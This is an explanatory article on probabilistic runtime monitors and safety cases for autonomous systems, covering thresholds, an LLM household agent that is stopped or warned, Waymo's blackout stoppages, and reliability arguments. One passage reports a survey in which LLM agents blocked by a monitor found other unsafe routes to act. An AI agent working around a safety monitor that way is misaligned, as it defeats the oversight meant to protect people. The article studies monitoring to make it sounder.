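The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. A warning of 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful, since each of the monitor's calculations takes about 0.1 seconds.

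A threshold of θ = 0.3 means that the monitor accepts a predicted risk of up to 70%. Under the cost rule, this makes sense only if intervening is about 70% as bad as a violation. The earlier risk threshold of 0.006 corresponds to θ = 0.994, which is far stricter than the setting that flagged every safe run. The paper does not report a calibration error, so its predicted probabilities may be far from the true ones. The team learned each chain from only 30 runs. For the driving scenarios, the paper's analysis calls for 185 to 1,016 runs to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

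In the household tasks, the agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The results show what different responses cost:

| Response | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

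Warning the agent was both safer and more productive than stopping it at θ = 0.5. The best response depends on the ratio of how bad an unsafe outcome is to how good a completed task is. Compared with no monitor, the warning lowers the unsafe share by 26.56 percentage points and the completed share by 11.64, so it is worthwhile if the ratio is at least 0.44. Above a ratio of about 3.1, stopping the agent at θ = 0.7 is better, and above 3.8, stopping it at θ = 0.9 is better.

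Intervening can also lead an agent into new danger. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. For such agents, the risk b after an intervention can be high.

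### When stopping blocks the road

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis there, designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote operator to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars on the road. On the day of the power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

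Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the California regulator that its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to operators rose far above normal and took longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary congestion.

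The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another incident delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

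Waymo does not say in its filing whether its cars request help when an estimated probability crosses a threshold, so the case doesn't show how well probabilistic monitors work. It is evidence about the cost of stopping, and it shows that C can change quickly. Suppose operators can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. The queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 6 minutes. If the delay raises C from 5 to 50, the intervention threshold rises from 0.006 to 0.051.

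The harm from an intervention also depends on what the other cars are doing. One car that stops in a quiet street does little harm, but a power cut can trigger requests for help from hundreds of cars at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, notes that some Waymo cars were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

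A higher threshold alone would let cars take greater risks at intersections. Waymo instead reduced its cars' need to ask for help. It can now mark a region as having a power cut to give its cars more context, and an alert warns staff when requests suddenly increase. These changes address power cuts specifically. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

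### Choosing between plans and speeds

Probabilities can also help a machine work faster when conditions allow. Suppose engineers accept a risk of at most 0.006 per mission and the underwater vehicle can travel at three speeds. At higher speeds it inspects more of the pipe but has less time to react.

| Speed | Value of the inspection | Risk in clear water | Risk in murky water |
|---|---|---|---|
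| 1.0 m/s | 10 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 1.5 m/s | 15 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 2.0 m/s | 20 | 0.015 | 0.040 |

The best permitted speed is 1.5 m/s in clear water and 1.0 m/s in murky water. A vehicle with one fixed speed for all conditions would have to travel at 1.0 m/s. A system can also choose between backup controllers. Jäger and colleagues prepare several in advance and let the system choose one during operation, for example to recover faster. The decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

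*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* solves a stricter version of the problem, in which the system maximises its expected performance while guaranteeing safety. This problem always has an optimal switching rule that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

If engineers limit only the average risk, some missions can be much riskier than the average. In clear water, the vehicle could travel at 2.0 m/s on 18% of its missions and at 1.5 m/s on the rest. The average value would rise from 15 to 15.9 and the average risk would be just under 0.006, but each of the faster missions would have a risk of 0.015. To prevent this, engineers have to apply the limit to every mission separately.

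Comparing plans also requires a more accurate monitor than enforcing a limit does. A conservative monitor, which never reports less than the true risk, is enough to keep the risk below 0.006. But suppose it reports risks of 0.002 and 0.005 for two plans whose true risks are 0.002 and 0.0005. Both plans are within the limit, but a vehicle that chose the lower reported risk would take the more dangerous plan.

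## Using monitor evidence in a safety case

An operator who wants a vehicle to choose its own speed from estimated risks usually has to convince a regulator, a customer or someone else first. In many industries, operators do this with a *safety case*. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes its three elements: claims, which state the harms covered and the acceptable level of risk; evidence, which consists of analyses, reviews and tests; and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claims. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the approach to a British committee of the 1970s, which found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect.

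### Where a monitor enters the argument

A monitor can be one of the safeguards that a safety case relies on. If the case claims that the underwater vehicle surfaces in time to avoid hitting the pipe, the evidence has to include how often the monitor misses a danger. Engineers write the safety case before the vehicle goes into service, so a monitor can also check whether the case is still correct.

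Rushby suggests writing the steps of the argument as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

In words, the requirement R follows from the design S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. This is a conditional guarantee like those in the earlier sections, and writing it out gives engineers a list of assumptions to monitor.

Not all safety assumptions can be monitored. On 1 August 2005, the unit that measures the motion of a Boeing 777 restarted during a flight near Perth, Australia. Two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart software assumed that at most one would be. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs. A monitor for this assumption would have had to recognise the faulty accelerometers, and Rushby concludes that this was not feasible.

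Engineers can also monitor the wrong thing. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge issued the correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the fuel pumps. The backup systems would have taken over only if both fuel computers had reported a failure. Since the mistake was in the requirements, a monitor that compared the computers with their requirements would not have detected the problem. Rushby recommends monitoring conditions closer to the safety of the whole aircraft, such as "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour".

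Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose a systematic way to find such conditions. For each claim in the safety case, engineers ask what could prove it wrong during operation and which observations would reveal this. These are some of the results for a self-driving car:

| Claim | How it could turn out wrong | What to monitor |
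|---|---|---|
| The object detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road than required | Missed detections across the fleet |
| The test cases cover the conditions of use | The cars meet other conditions | Conditions during operation |
| The test vehicle represents the cars in service | Someone has modified the cars since | Vehicle change reports |

Engineers also have to decide which value triggers a response, such as a certain number of missed detections in a set period. Metrics like this, which track during operation whether a system is as safe as expected, are called *safety performance indicators*. As the last row shows, the monitor can be an office procedure instead of a program on the vehicle.

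### Contracts that reopen the argument

In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat link each monitored failure rate to the part of the safety case that depends on it. Their example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods in a warehouse where people also work. The hazard is that the vehicle stops detecting obstacles while moving. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine to cause a hazard, gives the probability of this hazard. The failure rates in the tree come from sources such as handbooks and suppliers, so they may not match the rates in this warehouse.

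Jaradat and Punnekkat first rank the components by how much more likely the hazard becomes when each one fails. If the control system fails, the vehicle is certain to lose obstacle detection, which makes the hazard 13.6 million times as likely. If one of the two laser scanners fails, the hazard becomes only 26 times as likely, because the other scanner still works.

The control system therefore gets a *safety contract*, which guarantees fewer than 3.41 × 10⁻¹² dangerous failures per hour. The contract also lists the assumptions behind this guarantee, such as that the environment resembles the one in which the supplier measured the failure rate. If the observed rate reaches the limit, the contract is broken, and engineers can follow its references to the parts of the fault tree and the safety case that they need to revisit.

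The limit on control system failures is much stricter than necessary because the paper calculates the probability of the hazard over a year of 8,760 hours but compares it with a maximum of 10⁻⁷ per hour. With consistent units, the control system could have a failure rate of almost 10⁻⁷ per hour.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, November 2025) describes a framework that also allows for probabilities. Engineers attach monitors to individual claims. An assumption monitor reopens a claim when it detects a violation, and a confidence monitor reopens it when a score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. Engineers then decide which evidence to renew, based on its cost and on how critical the claim is. So far, the team has built only the design-time part, which updates the argument when verification results change,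 and has demonstrated it on a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility.

A single low output is a poor reason to re-examine a claim about a whole fleet. An output of 0.5 in murky water may match the prediction in the safety case for those conditions. The average over many missions is more informative, because the average output of a calibrated monitor equals the share of cases in which the assumption holds. If a safety case includes the claim that the perception assumption holds 98% of the time, but the outputs average 0.93 over a thousand missions, either the claim is wrong or the monitor is no longer calibrated. Engineers have to investigate both possibilities.

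### A complex system backed by a simple one

When a monitor acts as a safeguard, the safety case must quantify how much the monitor reduces the risk. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed an argument for this using the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have a probability of at most 0.001 of failing when the reactor needs to shut down. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut the reactor down, so a shutdown fails only if both fail.

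Let pA be the probability that the complex system A fails on a random demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. For the simple system B, engineers estimate something different: the probability pB that it is *imperfect*, or in other words that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the two can never fail together. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Therefore

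P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA · pB

If both probabilities are 0.001, the two systems fail together on at most one demand in a million.

Multiplying is valid here because whether B has a flaw is a fixed property of its design, and knowing it would not help predict whether A will fail on this particular demand.

The same step would be wrong for two systems that both fail occasionally, because some demands are hard for both, as murky water is for the two sonars. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on 10% of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each system then has a failure probability of 0.001. But even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all demands, which is a hundred times the product. The general formula is

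P(both fail) = pA · pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where θA and θB are the two systems' probabilities of failure on a given demand. The covariance measures how far the same demands are hard for both systems, and engineers rarely know it.

Even a simple, carefully verified system can share a cause of failure with the complex one, for example if the engineers misunderstood what both systems had to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such cases, giving a bound of about C + pA · pB. In Rushby's slides *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, C is 0.00001, in line with the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes. The bound is 0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011. Most of this comes from C, so halving pB would lower the total by less than 5%.

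This argument suits formally verified yes-or-no monitors, such as those that ModelPlex produces. Rushby considers a pB of 0.001 achievable for such monitors. He expects most of the remaining doubt to be about whether the engineers wrote down the right condition, so a theorem prover with about a one in 10,000 chance of error is good enough.

A probabilistic monitor for learned perception doesn't qualify, because engineers already know that it sometimes misses dangers. Its pB is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than pA alone. Replacing "perfect" with "conservative" might not solve this, because a monitor may stop being conservative when conditions change. Unusually murky water can make both the perception network and its monitor fail. This common cause belongs in C, which may then no longer be small.

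The bound also covers only missed dangers. False alarms depend on the monitor alone, so a reliable main system does not reduce them. Rushby therefore accepts a monitor that warns a pilot about low fuel, but not one that reacts to an anomaly by restarting the data bus for the cockpit displays.

### How much testing can show

Engineers can support a pA of 0.001 by testing. If a system fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n runs is

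(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is about e^(−np) when p is small, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 runs. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible down to about one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 runs. The test demands must be as varied as those in real operation, and engineers must be able to tell reliably whether each run succeeded.

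Aviation sets much stricter targets. Littlewood and Rushby describe one way to derive the usual figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none should occur in the life of the fleet, each failure can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Confirming this rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

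The warehouse contract has the same problem. A thousand vehicles running around the clock accumulate 8.76 million hours a year. They would need to run for about 100,000 years without a failure to confirm the paper's limit, or about 3.4 years to confirm the one with consistent units. But one failure in the first year would break the contract under either limit. Monitoring can therefore refute a very low failure rate much sooner than it can confirm one.

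Suppose a monitor reports a risk of one in a million for the next 30 seconds. To confirm this figure, engineers would need three million independent situations in which the monitor gave this report and no violation followed. Even if the report is exactly right, they should expect about three violations in that many situations, and they have only a 5% chance of seeing none. Showing that the risk is below one in 100,000 is more realistic. This takes 300,000 situations, and if the report is exactly right, there is a 74% chance of seeing no violations. Even with no failures, the 194 runs in the pipeline experiments could have shown only that the risk was below about 1.5%.

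A figure of one in a million therefore usually comes from a model, and the model may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that takes this into account. If q is the probability that the argument behind a risk estimate is correct, the overall risk is

q · (risk if it is correct) + (1 − q) · (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a monitor reports a risk of one in a million. An assessor is 99% sure that the monitor's model is correct and expects a risk of 0.001 if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011, about eleven times the reported figure. If the monitor reported one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about 0.00001.

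### The dispute over numerical confidence

The 99% in this example is an assessor's judgement, and Graydon and Holloway doubt that anyone can calculate reliably with such numbers. They reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Most of the inventors had given an example with a plausible result but had not tested their method in an experiment. Graydon and Holloway looked for cases where the methods go wrong, often by changing the inventors' examples, and found implausible results for nine of the twelve.

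Bloomfield and Rushby restate some of these cases. In one, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. If confidence in the list drops to 0.01%, the result drops only to 86.4%, although the list is now almost certainly incomplete. In another case, a method averages the confidence in two claims, 95% and 50%, to get 72.5%. If an engineer splits the stronger claim into ten claims with 95% confidence each, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

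Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system can go into service.

In reply, Bloomfield and Rushby propose checking the logic of the argument before calculating anything. An argument that relies on a hazard list with 0.01% confidence would fail this check. Their method also multiplies confidence in the other claims by confidence in the list, so if confidence in the other claims is 90%, the result is 76.5% with the original list and 0.009% with the bad one. They consider the splitting example contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each justify less confidence than one large campaign.

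They also argue that words can be as misleading as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they acknowledge that numbers contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on calculated risks despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

The reply shows that a more careful method avoids these particular errors, but it does not include the kind of experiment Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves want the numbers only as a supplement, for example to compare two arguments or to decide where more evidence is worth gathering. They report that practitioners in several surveys showed little enthusiasm for numerical methods.

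Engineers can check a monitor's calibration on recorded cases, but an assessor who is 95% confident in one particular safety case has no comparable record to check that confidence against. The objection is therefore weaker for a monitor that engineers have calibrated on many cases. It still applies fully to a reported risk of one in a million, which engineers can rarely check by counting.

### What current rules ask of monitors

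The most detailed requirements are in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). It applies the Simplex architecture, mainly in uncrewed aircraft, to functions that designers cannot certify in the usual way, such as neural networks. The standard calls the backup a *recovery function*. One of its examples is a system that prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, where the human pilot is the function that cannot be certified.

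Under the standard, the monitor must select exactly one source of commands at any time and activate a recovery function when a threshold is exceeded. Designers have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They may use the system only in situations for which they have shown in advance that a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can handle it. The standard also recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms.

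The monitor's final output is thus a choice between controllers, but the requirements don't rule out basing it on a probability. The required level of assurance is a bigger obstacle. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the revision of the standard, explains that the monitor and the recovery function need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. A neural network that estimates confidence would therefore be as hard to certify as the network it monitors. A precomputed table of risks, like the one for the water tanks, might be easier to certify, but the state estimator it depends on would need the same level of assurance.

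UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, covers how to build and evaluate a safety case for self-driving vehicles. It includes metrics, but according to UL it sets no pass-or-fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. Developers have to choose and defend their own. A calibrated monitor could therefore provide evidence for such a case, if the developer can justify the calibration.

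Two ISO documents also apply to road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but cannot cope with the situation, such as when low sun blinds a camera. It allows statistical evidence in the form of numerical targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and calls for manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles after release. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this kind of safety work to AI components and calls for a structured argument that they are safe.

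European aviation rules for machine learning are still in development. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover systems that assist or team with people and use supervised or unsupervised learning. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, so the proposal would not yet cover a controller trained like the underwater vehicle's.

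In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA counts performance monitoring as part of the evidence for an AI system and asks for a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. A monitor's probabilities could enter the assessment through this link. For the most critical functions, however, those probabilities would have to support a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, far below what engineers can confirm by testing the monitor.
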